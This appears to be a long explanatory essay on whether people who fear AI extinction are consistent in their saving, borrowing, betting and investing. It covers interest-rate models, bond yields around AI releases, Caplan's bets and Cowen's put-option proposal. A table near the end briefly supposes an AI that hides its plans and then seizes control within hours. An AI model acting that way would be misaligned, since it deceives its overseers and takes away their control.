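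Mowshowitz makes a better argument, that someone who has burned through their savings will find it hard to admit a mistake because doing so means facing ruin. He mentions Cate Hall, who acted on a confident prediction in an earlier episode and later said publicly that she had been very wrong. He was there for some of it, and thinks people in that circle had largely picked up the belief from each other. He therefore warns against burning one's bridges just to satisfy people who ask why one hasn't, which he calls a "really bad reason". Doing so would also persuade few challengers (Soares got the label "AI Death Cult" in response).

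He also recalls that staff at the RAND Corporation, which planned American nuclear strategy, were famous for not saving for old age, since they expected to die before they could use the money. He thinks this was perhaps not so crazy, given how close the Cold War came to disaster. Chow and colleagues cite a few papers which found that people who saw a higher risk of nuclear war saved less, but consider the evidence severely limited. The comparison with nuclear war is therefore less helpful to advocates than it first seems, because although most people who feared the bomb kept their pensions, some of those who feared it most and knew most about it did not.

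### From one saver to the bond market

If enough people stopped saving, interest rates would rise, because lenders would become scarce and borrowers would have to offer more. Solving the formula for the interest rate gives *r* = *ρ* + *h* + *γg*, where *g* is now the growth of spending across the economy. The rate should rise when people expect to die (*h*) and also when they expect to be much richer (*g*), because somebody who will be rich next year has little reason to save today.

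In January 2023, Chow and colleagues turned this into a test of what investors expect from AI. They use the same equation, counting the risk of death as part of impatience. In their account, aligned AI, which does what people want, would make the economy grow explosively, while unaligned AI would kill everyone. Expecting either outcome should push up the real interest rate on long-term bonds, so a low rate is evidence that investors expect neither.

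With γ of 1 and impatience of 1%, a jump in growth from 2% to 30% a year would raise the real interest rate from 3% to 31%. The real rate on 30-year US government bonds was 1.6% at the end of 2022. In the autumn of 2021 the British government sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real rate of −2.4%, so the buyers accepted a loss after inflation over half a century. Chow and colleagues see no sign in this that the buyers expected either explosive growth or extinction.

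The economists then built a model in which each year brings some chance of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. They took the chances from a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra: 2% a year until 2030, 3% until 2036 and 4% until 2052. The model assumes that when transformative AI arrives, there is a 15% chance that humanity dies and an 85% chance that growth jumps to 30%. It then gives the real rate on a 30-year bond under different timelines, compared with 2.8% in a model without transformative AI.

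| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra's forecast) | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

Real rates had never gone above 5% in their data. They concluded that investors gave very little probability to transformative AI arriving within ten years, and probably not much to its arrival within thirty to fifty. They thought other people should take this as evidence for longer timelines, because investors are usually good at using information.

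But if investors are wrong, the economists think there is a lot of money to be made. A rise of three percentage points in long-term rates would cut the value of US government bonds by at least $1 trillion, and anyone who had bet against the bonds would collect some of it. Much as Cowen would, the economists ask believers in short timelines to consider how much they could earn if this is "your true belief in your heart of hearts". They cite Paul Christiano, who has written that he is or was betting against 30-year government bonds. They also suggest borrowing at the low rate to pay for AI safety research now, which would provide the good use for the money that Mowshowitz found missing.

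The model predicts similar interest rates whether people expect AI to go well or badly. When Chow and colleagues raised the chance of unaligned AI from 0% to 100%, the predicted rate rose only from 5.8% to 6.3%. A low rate is therefore evidence against the enthusiasts as much as against the advocates, and a high rate would not show which group was right. Because the rate reflects the saving of millions of people, it also can't show whether any particular advocate is sincere. Cowen could use a low rate to argue that the danger is small, but not to show that the advocates secretly agree.

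### Does the theory hold?

Chow and colleagues had reasonable evidence linking real interest rates to growth. In the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, higher real rates had tended to come before faster growth. They admit that the data points overlap and that the pattern does not prove causation. They expanded the work in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), which uses professional inflation forecasts from 89 countries over thirty years. The paper also uses surprises in the value of new patents to test whether better growth prospects cause higher rates, and finds that they do.

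There is much less evidence for the link with extinction, since nobody has a record of how the risk of extinction has changed over time. The best evidence they found concerns individuals. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. In an experiment there, people who had underestimated their life expectancy invested more in crops and livestock after researchers told them the real figures. This makes it likely that people who expected extinction would save less, but it does not show how many people would have to expect it before bond yields moved.

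Critics of the argument have concentrated on that number. Suppose a well-informed investor becomes convinced that AI will kill everyone in five years. Betting that interest rates will rise is worthwhile only if other people come to agree while there is still time to enjoy the winnings. Otherwise the investor's best response is to spend more, but no single investor can spend enough to affect the world's supply of savings. That might take tens of millions of worried households. On this view, the interest rate reflects what comfortable savers believe more than what the best-informed traders think.

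Interest rates could still rise long before most households noticed anything. A trader who expected the public to become alarmed a year before the catastrophe would want to bet against bonds before then, and other traders would try to get in earlier still. Chow and colleagues accept that this fails if the catastrophe comes overnight, but they think anyone who relies on that exception should check that they really expect both a sudden catastrophe and a market that is slow to anticipate it. Advocates differ on how much warning there would be. Cowen reports that those he met expected a complete surprise, and a low interest rate is weak evidence against their view. It is stronger evidence against anyone who expects years of visible alarm first.

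Fear of a catastrophe that leaves survivors has the opposite effect on interest rates, as Chow and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who expects a ruined economy wants safe savings to live on, so they will lend to the government at a lower rate. Buck Shlegeris's 20% includes bioweapons and a major war, and in some of those futures a government bond would be very good to own. The bond market combines the trades of people who fear these disasters with those of people who fear extinction, and their effects on rates partly cancel.

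Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Economists have built models in which growth consists largely of new kinds of goods. If you expect AI to bring a treatment for ageing in fifteen years, you may want to have money to buy it then. More growth then gives you a reason to save, and the interest rate need not rise.

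Inequality may be the most serious difficulty. Chow and colleagues considered whether AI might make only a small elite rich, and replied that the elite's wealth would dominate the market anyway. But Caleb Maresca has since built a model in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year while the return on safe lending falls to near zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). The gains go to people who own risky assets such as shares. Workers who hold safe savings may expect to be poorer, so they keep saving. His model from the year before, in which households compete to be wealthy before AI arrives, produced substantially higher rates. Since reasonable assumptions can lead to either higher or lower rates, the level of interest rates alone is weak evidence of what investors expect.

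### Bond yields around AI releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi 2025, revised July 2026) examines how bond yields moved around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. If investors thought each release brought explosive growth or extinction closer, long-term yields should have risen.

Yields fell by an average of more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and the drop lasted about six weeks. To test whether this could be luck, Andrews and Farboodi compared the results with those for 5,000 sets of random dates, each with the same number of dates per year as the real releases. After adjusting for testing many bonds at once, they found that a movement as large as the real one would happen by chance about 4% of the time over the 15 trading days either side of a release,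 and 13% of the time over 30 days either side. The 30-day result is not strong evidence.

They also separated the releases by how forecasts on the site Metaculus changed. The expected date of general AI moved closer around the time of 17 releases and further away around the time of 13. Yields fell clearly around the 17 and showed no reliable change around the other 13. So bond yields do appear to respond to AI progress, but in the opposite direction to the one Chow and colleagues predicted.

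In the simplest economic model, a falling yield means that investors expect either slower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, whether extinction or unlimited plenty. Taken literally, the model implies that the average AI release cut investors' estimate of the yearly chance of such an outcome by about 0.1 percentage points, and that all thirty releases together cut it by almost 3 points. It is hard to believe that thirty new AI models reassured investors that much about extinction, especially when the models were exceeding expectations. Andrews and Farboodi call the figures surprisingly large and the economic model's assumptions implausible.

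They have some direct evidence that a changing risk of extinction does not fully explain the changes in bond prices. An ordinary government bond and an inflation-linked one that mature on the same day are equally worthless if nobody is alive on that day. A change in the chance of extinction should therefore raise or lower both prices by the same proportion and leave the ratio between them unchanged. But the ratio changed for bonds with nine years or more to run, so investors must have changed their minds about something else as well, possibly long-term inflation.

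Maresca's account, in which the gains go to people other than the typical bondholder, would explain the fall. A glut of savings would also explain it, if AI makes rich people richer and they save most of the extra money. Or investors may think that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer, but the price of insurance against a US government default did not move as this would suggest. Andrews and Farboodi do not claim to be able to tell which explanation is right.

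*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren 2025) makes the result look less secure. Björkegren added models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, for a total of 47 models. Yields fell by about a tenth of a percentage point around the closed releases, as before, but rose by about the same amount around the open ones. Across all the releases, the effect was roughly zero. He also found no meaningful difference between releases that brought forecasts of general AI closer and those that pushed them back, which conflicts with the pattern Andrews and Farboodi report.

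Open and closed models use similar technology, so presumably one wouldn't raise the risk of extinction while the other lowered it. The split makes more sense if investors are thinking about who will profit from AI, or how much companies will borrow to use it. It could also be a coincidence of timing, since the samples are small. In either case, the bond market doesn't yet clearly show how likely investors think extinction is, so it doesn't offer much support to either Cowen or an advocate.

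### Real rates in 2026

Long-term interest rates have risen since Chow and colleagues wrote. A personal finance newsletter, *Are We in a Bubble?*, reported in mid-2026 that the yield on 30-year US government bonds had hit 5.2%, the highest in 19 years, and that the 10-year yield had recently reached 4.7%. These figures include compensation for inflation. If investors expected inflation of 2% to 2.5%, the 30-year real rate peaked at around 3%, compared with 1.6% at the end of 2022.

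If AI were the only cause, a rise of that size would imply a slightly more than 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 in the economists' model. The rise is far below the 6.5 points that even odds within ten years would require. This suggests that investors as a group still don't expect what many advocates expect, although the inequality and precautionary saving described above could be holding the rate down.

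AI is unlikely to be the only cause of higher interest rates, and may not be a cause at all. Chow and colleagues attribute the two-point rise during 2022 to inflation, the war in Ukraine and central banks raising rates. Heavy government borrowing and investors' worry that inflation will return can also push yields up. AI might also raise rates because companies borrow to build data centres, even if no one expects explosive growth or extinction. The most recent figures would then reflect the cost of building the technology, and be very little evidence of what investors think it will do.

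### Shapira's shares and Cowen's bonds

When Liron Shapira discussed Cowen's question with Robert Wright in October 2026, he defended share prices but partly conceded the point about interest rates. Shapira values shares by adding up their expected future profits, subtracting something for the chance of doom, and arrives at about 20 times next year's earnings, which is also what investors were paying for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. So an advocate can believe there is a serious chance of extinction and still think shares are fairly priced.

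A simple calculation shows how this can happen. If companies pay out all their profits, a share is worth next year's earnings divided by the following sum: the investor's required return plus the hazard rate minus the growth rate of profits. An ordinary investor who assumes no hazard, wants a 7% return and expects profits to grow by 2% a year divides by 5%, so he values the share at 20 times earnings. Shapira's 50% by 2050 is a hazard rate of about 2.9% a year. If he also wants 7% but expects AI to raise profit growth to 4.9%, his divisor is 7 + 2.9 − 4.9, which is also 5%. These inputs are only illustrative, but with them the extra growth offsets the extra danger, so he has no reason to think the shares are overpriced. The calculation doesn't settle whether he should still buy put options, as Cowen suggests.

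He granted that Cowen "has" him on interest rates. Bonds are harder to defend than shares because a bond pays a fixed amount, so its owner gets none of the extra profits from AI to make up for the danger. The prospect of growth is a further reason to spend now instead of lending. Suppose someone with Shapira's hazard rate has impatience of 1% and γ of 2, and expects their spending to grow by 1% a year. They would need a real return of about 5.9% to lend for the long term, roughly twice what the US government was paying. An advocate with those beliefs can keep an ordinary portfolio of shares without inconsistency, but they should own few long-term bonds, and if they are buying a house they should take the longest fixed-rate mortgage they can get.

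## Betting directly on the end of the world

Bryan Caplan also lends money to pessimists, although he calls the loans bets. Because the pessimist gets the money up front, the loans avoid a problem that makes an ordinary bet on extinction pointless. In an ordinary bet, the loser pays after the event, so an advocate who bets on extinction has to pay if humanity survives, and nobody is left to pay her if it doesn't. She cannot gain at any odds, so her refusal to bet is not evidence of what she believes.

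Caplan, as the optimist, therefore pays first, and the pessimist can spend the money while the world lasts.

### The terms of the two bets

Caplan (2017) published the terms of his first bet in Eliezer Yudkowsky's wording. In mid-January 2017 he sent Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface, so Yudkowsky would owe the money even after a catastrophe that killed 99% of people. Caplan also wins if somebody deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world.

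In the first half of 2026 Caplan paid Greg Colbourn $250. Colbourn owes him $500 on the same date, again adjusted for inflation. Caplan considers this a much better deal, because he will double his money in less than 4 years instead of 12. (The first bet actually runs for almost 13.)

Each bet works like a loan that the borrower never repays if AI ends the world. The table shows the interest rate on each loan after inflation, and how likely extinction has to be for the borrower to come out ahead.

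| | Yudkowsky | Colbourn |
|---|---|---|
| Caplan pays | $100 in January 2017 | $250 in the first half of 2026 |
| Borrower repays in January 2030, plus inflation | $200 | $500 |
| Length of the loan | 13 years | just under 4 years |
| Real interest rate | 5.5% a year | about 20% a year |
| Break-even credence in extinction by 2030 | 35% | 46% |
| The same credence as a hazard rate | 3.4% a year | about 16% a year |

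### Working out the break-even credence

Suppose an advocate receives $1 now and has to repay *k* dollars after *T* years if humanity survives. If her credence in extinction by then is *p*, she has a 1 − *p* chance of having to repay. With *r* as the yearly rate at which she would discount a later payment if there were no danger, the repayment costs her, in today's money, (1 − *p*) × *k* / (1 + *r*)^*T*. She gains if this is less than the $1 she received, which means that

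*p* > 1 − (1 + *r*)^*T* / *k*

Both of Caplan's bets have a *k* of 2. The first runs for 13 years, so with *r* at 2%, (1 + *r*)^*T* is 1.29 and the bet breaks even at a credence of about 35%. The second runs for three and three-quarter years, so (1 + *r*)^*T* is 1.08 and the bet breaks even at 46%.

Caplan argues that pessimists should find his 2026 terms more attractive than the earlier ones, because AI has developed much faster since 2017 than most people expected. But to accept the second bet, a pessimist must believe the annual risk is about five times as high as the first bet required. Liron Shapira's estimate of 50% by 2050 implies about 10% by January 2030 if the hazard rate is constant, so he should refuse. Bloom's professor, whose estimate is 99% over ten years, should expect an 82% chance of never having to repay, and should borrow as much as Caplan will lend.

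An advocate who gives extinction a 20% chance by 2030 should also refuse, because she would receive $250 and take on an expected cost of about $371. Someone with her stated belief should refuse, so her refusal can't be evidence that she doesn't hold it.

A challenger who wants to test that belief should offer her better terms. If she puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, she gains from any repayment below about $337. An optimist who sees no danger and can earn 2% elsewhere gains from any repayment above $269. If they agree on $300, each expects to be about $30 better off. An advocate who could use the money and still refused would need to explain why. But the optimist has to be 90% sure of getting the $300 back for the loan to be worthwhile, whereas at $500 a 54% chance is enough.

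### Why not go to a bank?

The economist Scott Sumner asked in a comment on Caplan's post how the bet differed from any other loan, since the end of the world would cancel his mortgage too. Caplan described the 2017 bet as primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. At that rate, he could have doubled his money without betting with Yudkowsky.

An advocate who can borrow for the same period at a real rate below 20% should prefer that loan to Caplan's 2026 terms, whatever probability she assigns to catastrophe. She may turn Caplan down only because she can borrow more cheaply elsewhere. Whether she should borrow at all depends on the yearly risk of catastrophe she expects.

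Colbourn had considered this before he bet with Caplan. In 2024 he made a larger bet, in which his opponent gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. Colbourn owes €20,000 plus inflation if he or his heirs are alive at the end of 2027. That is a real interest rate of about 21%, and people told him he could borrow for less. He replied that banks would not lend to him because his income was irregular. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10%, but that rate might rise. He also wanted to show publicly that he was serious, which a bank loan would not have done.

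He put his chance of never having to repay at about 50%, barely above the 46% he needed to break even, so the bet was almost neutral for him financially. Its main attraction was that PauseAI could use the money immediately to make extinction less likely.

### Betting as a test of sincerity

Caplan values betting for reasons unrelated to AI. On the economics blog Econlib in 2013, he argued that bets are a very good way to discover what people really think and to work out who is right. In his "Bettor's Oath" he promises not to shame a beaten opponent, who in his view has "far more honor" than people who never risk anything on what they say.

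Alex Tabarrok, who shares Marginal Revolution with Tyler Cowen, gave the idea its best-known slogan. Tabarrok (2012), in *A bet is a tax on bullshit*, defended the election forecaster Nate Silver after the public editor of The New York Times criticised him for offering to bet on his own forecast. Tabarrok thought the newspaper should make its pundits bet. In a passage quoted in Mother Jones' *The New York Times Should Run a Betting Market*, he proposes that the paper bet part of Silver's salary at the odds his model implies. It would pick a side at random and tell him which only after the election, so that he would want accurate odds but have no reason to want either candidate to win. This would not work for extinction, because half the time the paper would be betting that extinction happens, and nobody would be left to pay if it won.

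Cowen is less keen on public betting, and worries that it would become "a tax upon ideas". In a passage that Caplan answers on Econlib, he says Caplan believes scholars should be ashamed if they don't publicly bet their views. Caplan replies that this would be a tax on false ideas. He then concedes that it would also tax people for thinking out loud, but concludes that it falls on those who won't back down after constructive criticism.

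Cowen suggests that scholars might reveal their investments instead, since those are their real bets. Caplan disagrees in Econlib's *Bets Beat the Market Epistemically*. If you predict that unemployment will fall to 4% and investors already expect this, share prices reflect it and you have no reason to buy. But you should still be happy to bet against somebody who says you are wrong.

This is a good argument for betting on unemployment, where the winner can spend the money whichever side is right. In a bet on extinction, the timing of the payment and the advocate's need for money matter a great deal. An advocate can refuse because the timing is wrong or because they don't need the money, as easily as because they doubt the warning.

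An accepted bet is almost as hard to interpret. Yudkowsky commented under Caplan's post that his bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance". He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, on a Go match and on the presidential election, while Caplan had never lost one. Yudkowsky joked that he might use Caplan's record to save the world by getting him to bet on its survival, and the terms required Caplan to mention this plan when he announced the bet. The bet's arithmetic is therefore not good evidence that Yudkowsky thought extinction by 2030 was at least 35% likely.

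A reader who commented under the same post describes an older bet that would be more informative, if the description is correct. The reader reports paying Yudkowsky $10 in 2008. In return, Yudkowsky owes $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody creates superintelligent AI that is not aligned and the world is not destroyed. Ignoring interest, the bet is worth accepting for Yudkowsky only if he puts the chance of both happening below 1%. It comes close to testing the claim in the title of his book with Nate Soares, that if anyone builds such an AI, everyone dies. The reader could also collect any winnings, because Yudkowsky owes the money only if the world is not destroyed.

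### Spending the money and paying it back

Some critics think even Caplan's design gives neither side a good reason to agree. The advocate would have only a short and mostly useless period to spend the money if she is right, and the optimist has no reason to expect that she will have saved anything to repay him if she is wrong. She could reassure him by setting the repayment aside at the start, but at 2% interest she would need to lock away about $464 now to have $500 in 2030. Giving up $464 to get $250 is a bad bargain even if she is certain the world will end.

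The break-even formula avoids this by assuming that she repays from later earnings. One suggestion is to give her a year after the deadline to find the money. She could then spend everything before January 2030 and go back to saving if the world survives. This is sensible for a small debt, but for a large one the optimist would be relying on somebody who had deliberately reached the deadline with no money.

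Having limited time to spend the money is less of a problem if the advocate wants to use it to prevent the catastrophe. Colbourn wanted PauseAI to have €10,000 in 2024 because he thought it could do much more good then than €20,000 could at the end of 2027. An advocate who sees no useful way to spend money on prevention would have to take the bet for the few extra holidays or dinners that $250 can buy.

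Repayment is the harder problem. A reader of Caplan's 2017 post pointed out that Yudkowsky's reliability as a borrower is connected with his belief in the danger. Another thought the value of the bet depends more on whether both men remember and bother to settle in 2030 than on whether the world ends. Colbourn offered to bet up to $250,000 and to sell a house if he lost. But he was told that a contract secured on the house would probably not be enforceable, and he had trouble guaranteeing payment any other way.

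The optimist can tolerate these risks when the sum is $250. But a bet that small is not a costly signal, meaning an act that shows sincerity because an insincere person would find it too expensive. If humanity survives, Yudkowsky will be $100 worse off after 13 years, before inflation and interest. Plenty of people would pay that for the publicity alone. Few optimists would trust the advocate to repay a stake large enough to persuade a challenger.

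Reputation may be a more serious stake than the money. If people are still alive in 2030, commentators can say that Yudkowsky lost his bet about AI killing everyone, but if he is right, nobody will be left to report that he won. An advocate who gives extinction a 40% chance could gain financially from the 2017 terms and still decline them, because the advocate would most likely lose the bet, and the public would then take future warnings less seriously.

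### Betting on protective policies

Some advocates propose betting on policies that would make survival more likely, such as a US moratorium on data centres, a federal AI safety law or an agreement between the United States and China. If the policy passes, the advocate wins money and probably has more years to spend it. If it fails, she loses money she was less likely to live to spend.

Suppose a contract pays $1 if an AI moratorium passes before 2030, and someone who fears AI catastrophe gives this a 10% chance. She has no use for the money before retirement, and she thinks she has an 80% chance of reaching retirement if the moratorium passes and a 40% chance if it does not. If she keeps a dollar, there is a 44% chance that she will live to use it (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4). If she holds the contract, there is an 8% chance that it pays out and she lives to use the money (0.1 × 0.8). The contract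 is therefore worth about 18 cents to her (8/44 of a dollar), and she should buy it at 10 or even 15 cents although she thinks it will probably pay nothing.

The example assumes that money would be more useful to her after the policy passes, which may be wrong. If she wants to spend it on preventing catastrophe, a very good policy might leave little for her to do. Her money would achieve most if a decent policy passed or narrowly failed, and very little if nothing came close to passing. It's therefore hard to know which side of the bet would pay out when she most needs the money. A successful policy might also give researchers time to build a safe superintelligence, which could make most goods so cheap that her winnings hardly mattered.

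Betting on a policy can also work against it. Her $100 is no longer available for the campaign, and the bet gives whoever took the other side a reason to want the moratorium to fail. These effects hardly matter for one small bet, but they could matter if a whole movement put its savings into such contracts.

The proposal makes sense as a hedge for an advocate who mainly wants the money for her own old age, but it is a poor way to prove sincerity. A lobbyist who simply thinks the moratorium has a 20% chance of passing would buy the same contract at 15 cents, and a challenger could not tell the two buyers apart. If many advocates bought the contract as a hedge, they would also push its price above the real chance that the moratorium passes, making the market less useful to everyone else.

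*Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* describes a similar bet between Remmelt and Marcus. Remmelt wins $25,000 if the AI market crashes by the end of 2026 and otherwise pays $5,000. A crash means that at least two of three revenue figures, for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia's data-centre business, fall below set levels. The odds imply a 16.67% probability of a crash. But $25,000 would be especially useful to a campaigner against AI companies after a crash, because weaker companies would be easier to restrict. Remmelt could therefore reasonably accept those odds while thinking the probability of a crash is somewhat lower than 16.67%.

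### Betting on what AI does to the economy

Most people who bet about AI choose a question that can be settled while both sides are alive. In February 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer, in *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, challenged Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and whom deBoer regards as an AI enthusiast. DeBoer was tired of predictions and wanted people to show him what AI was already doing. He offered to bet $5,000 that the economy would remain basically "normal" through February 2029, according to *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off*. The economist Arnold Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, quotes deBoer as saying he chose the economy because unemployment and wages are measurable, while terms like AGI are vague enough for people to keep changing what they mean.

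Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* lists his 17 conditions, which must all hold on 14 February 2029 for him to win. Even extreme economic outcomes would count as normal. Unemployment can reach 18%. After inflation, the economy can shrink by 30% or grow by 35%, and the S&P 500 can fall by 60% or more than triple. Users of Manifold, a site where people bet play money on forecasts, gave him a 60% chance of winning.

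DeBoer's weakest condition is that no occupational category in the official statistics loses half its jobs. He didn't specify whether he meant the 23 broad categories or the much narrower ones, one of which is interpreters and translators. If the narrow ones count, he could lose the bet because half of translators' jobs disappeared, even if the rest of the economy looked much as it does now. On a separate Manifold market, this condition had a 71% chance of holding, compared with 86% for the one on economic growth. *zeshen's Shortform* sides with deBoer on every condition except this one.

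DeBoer could also lose for reasons unconnected with AI. In a comment on a post by Kling, he defended the 18% limit by saying that unemployment had reached 15% only about five years earlier, for reasons other than AI. He said he had found it difficult to set limits that another kind of catastrophe wouldn't break.

Alexander does not seem to have accepted. According to TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), a summary of an interview with deBoer, Alexander preferred a ten-year bet, and the two had not agreed on terms by 18 February. DeBoer saw the longer term as a retreat from an extravagant claim to a safer one. That would be a fair complaint against someone who had predicted mass unemployment within three years, but someone who expects most of the disruption in the 2030s has good reason to ask for a longer bet.

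Even if someone accepted a version of deBoer's bet, it would mainly test whether AI will be transformative, the first of Yglesias's two propositions, and would provide little evidence about whether AI could kill everyone. If deBoer wins, people who expected upheaval by 2029 should expect it later, but someone who gives extinction a 10% chance by 2050 would barely need to change that estimate. If he loses because the economy has grown by 40%, Cowen could say he had always expected AI to make people richer.

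Caplan also has a bet of this kind, described in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, suspects that AI will change the world economy dramatically but is undecided whether for better or worse. He wins $5,000 if, by the end of 2044, Caplan thinks it plausible that at least one of their conditions for dramatic change has come true. Someone who warns of AI catastrophe and someone enthusiastic about AI could both take Karnofsky's side.

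A bet from August 2026 has larger stakes and tighter wording. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others have staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US output per person is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Comparing output with its earlier peak rules out a win through recovery from a recession, the sort of accident that worried deBoer. Nobody has put money aside, so each side is relying on the other's reputation.

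The odds imply a 20% chance of explosive growth, but MacAskill's side can collect only if people are left to pay. An advocate who expected AI to cause explosive growth and then kill everyone within months might well decline the bet, even if she thought such growth more than 20% likely. The bet also measures output per person, counting only humans. If a disaster killed half of all Americans and left the automated factories running, output per person could rise by far more than 15%, and Moll would owe $40,000 to a charity working on AI safety.

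## Shorting the market and buying put options

Caplan's bets work only if an optimist pays first and trusts the advocate to pay the money back. Tyler Cowen's proposal avoids this problem because the advocate can trade with strangers on an exchange that guarantees payment. If investors become afraid of AI before it kills anyone, share prices will fall, and she can collect her winnings while she can still spend them. Whether she should make the trade therefore depends more on how likely she thinks this earlier fall is than on how likely she thinks extinction is.

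### Cowen's case

Cowen set out the idea in two posts in October 2024. In one, about the weakness of the advocates' argument, he responds to the claim that nobody can short the apocalypse. He says advocates can profit from early signs of deterioration by shorting some markets or buying investments that gain when prices swing more widely. Those with no use for the money, he adds, could send it to Somalia to relieve suffering in the last few years before the catastrophe.

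The other post, Marginal Revolution's *Effective Altruists and finance theory*, is about effective altruists, members of a movement that uses evidence to look for the best ways of doing good. Many of them worry about AI. Cowen admires how quickly they master other people's subjects, but says he has never met one who understands finance equally well. He lists ten poor replies to his question, including "I don't know when the world is going to end", "what do I need money for?" and "did the stock market predict Hitler and WWII?" He leaves readers to work out most of the mistakes, but he answers people who ask why they should have to gamble. He says that, given their other views, they would be hedging, which means holding something that pays out when the rest of their plans go wrong.

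He finds it especially odd that no advocate has ever told him AI will soon be good enough to explain how to short the market, even though advocates expect it to be capable of destroying humanity. He does credit one pessimist, the blogger Aella, with being in essence short. He also thinks that anyone who considers the trade will start to see market prices as a referendum on the forecasts of doom. In his view, prices give those forecasts "zero support".

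In his August 2026 post, Cowen asks less of the advocate, suggesting that she keep most of her money in shares and spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options that pay only after a very large fall in the market. If she is wrong, she can think of the cost as a mistaken insurance policy. He believes that many of the bad scenarios, and perhaps almost all, include disasters that would let her cash in well before everyone dies. Some advocates say that markets price such risks badly. Cowen replies that the puts must then be too cheap, which is another reason to buy them.

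In Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026), Cowen answered more objections, several of them raised by Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast. If advocates don't know which shares to short, Cowen says, the danger can't be very systemic. If they don't know when the trouble will come, they can keep buying puts, so they don't need a ten-year contract. And if the world ends without warning, a buyer who paid for the puts out of savings won't have lived any less well. Cowen also suspects, though his financial argument doesn't depend on it, that so many smart people make these mistakes because a costly but manageable problem would be too mundane for them, and because the larger fear holds their group together.

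### How a short position and a put work

To short a stock, an investor borrows a share, sells it, and later buys one back to return to the lender. Suppose she sells at $100. If the price falls to $60, she buys the share back and keeps $40, minus the lender's fee. If it rises to $300, she loses $200. Her possible loss has no limit, and as the price climbs, her broker can demand more cash or close the position.

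She can therefore predict a crash correctly and still lose money. If AI makes companies so profitable that the share price triples to $300, and a panic then halves it to $150, she has to pay $150 for a share she sold at $100.

A put option limits her loss to the premium. Suppose the share trades at $100 and she pays $1 for the right to sell it at $70 at any time in the next year. Traders call this put far out of the money, because the price has to fall a long way before the right is worth using. If the share drops to $50, she can buy it at $50 and sell it at $70, a gain of $20, or 20 times the premium. If it stays above $70, the put expires and she has lost $1.

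She can also reset the level every year. If the share has tripled to $300, her next put might let her sell at $210 for a premium of $3, and would pay her $60 if the share fell to $150. For someone expecting a boom before the crash, the puts Cowen recommended in 2026 are much better than a short position. On Marginal Revolution, Cowen recalls the trader Victor Niederhoffer's view that an investor should never be net short, and says his own is not so different.

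His suggested budget doesn't suit everyone, though. At these illustrative prices, $10,000 buys puts on $1 million of shares. If an advocate with $200,000 in shares spent that much and the market halved, she would gain $200,000 on the puts and lose $100,000 on the shares. She would be betting on a crash rather than insuring against one. Every year without a crash would cost her 5% of her portfolio, most of what shares usually earn. Puts covering only the shares she owns would cost her $2,000 a year.

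### When a put pays

Tom Chivers objected that shorting would be a terrible idea in the boom he expects, and pointless if AI kills everyone. Cowen's puts are for a third possibility, in which investors panic some time before the catastrophe. The table also includes a fourth, in which the market crashes but no catastrophe follows.

| What share prices do | How it might happen | Short position | Put renewed every year |
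|---|---|---|---|
| Crash before the catastrophe | A series of AI disasters frightens investors over many months | Gains, unless prices have first risen a lot | Pays |
| Boom until the catastrophe | AI enriches companies until it takes control | Loses heavily | Expires worthless each year |
| Have no time to react | An AI hides its plans, then acts within hours | Nobody collects | Nobody collects |
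| Crash without a catastrophe | AI companies earn too little to cover their costs | Gains, unless prices have first risen a lot | Pays |

Chivers's reply is therefore a good argument against shorting the market but an incomplete one against buying puts. If the market booms as he expects, he loses only the premium on a put. To reject puts, he also has to argue that a crash before the catastrophe is too unlikely to justify the premium.

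Bets against the market may not pay even if a catastrophe comes with plenty of warning. Companies run by AI might go on trading profitably with each other while people grow poorer and lose control, so share prices could keep rising. Hindustan Times' *You can't trade your way through the AI apocalypse* calls the most extreme dangers "intrinsically unhedgeable", because whoever sold the protection will not be around to pay.

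The last row of the table is a problem for Cowen's test of sincerity. Somebody who thinks AI is an overpriced fad has good reason to buy the same puts as somebody who thinks it will kill us. If Cowen learned that an advocate owned some, he still wouldn't know whether she feared superintelligence or expected disappointing profits.

### What the put is worth to an advocate

Suppose an advocate thinks there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe in the next 20 years, and a 50% chance that a market crash would come before it. That makes a 5% chance of such a crash over the period, or about 0.25% a year, on top of the risk of ordinary crashes, which sellers already include in the price. If a one-year put pays 20 times its premium in a crash, the extra risk adds 0.0025 × 20, or 5% of the premium, to its expected payout. For every $10,000 she spends on puts, that is $500.

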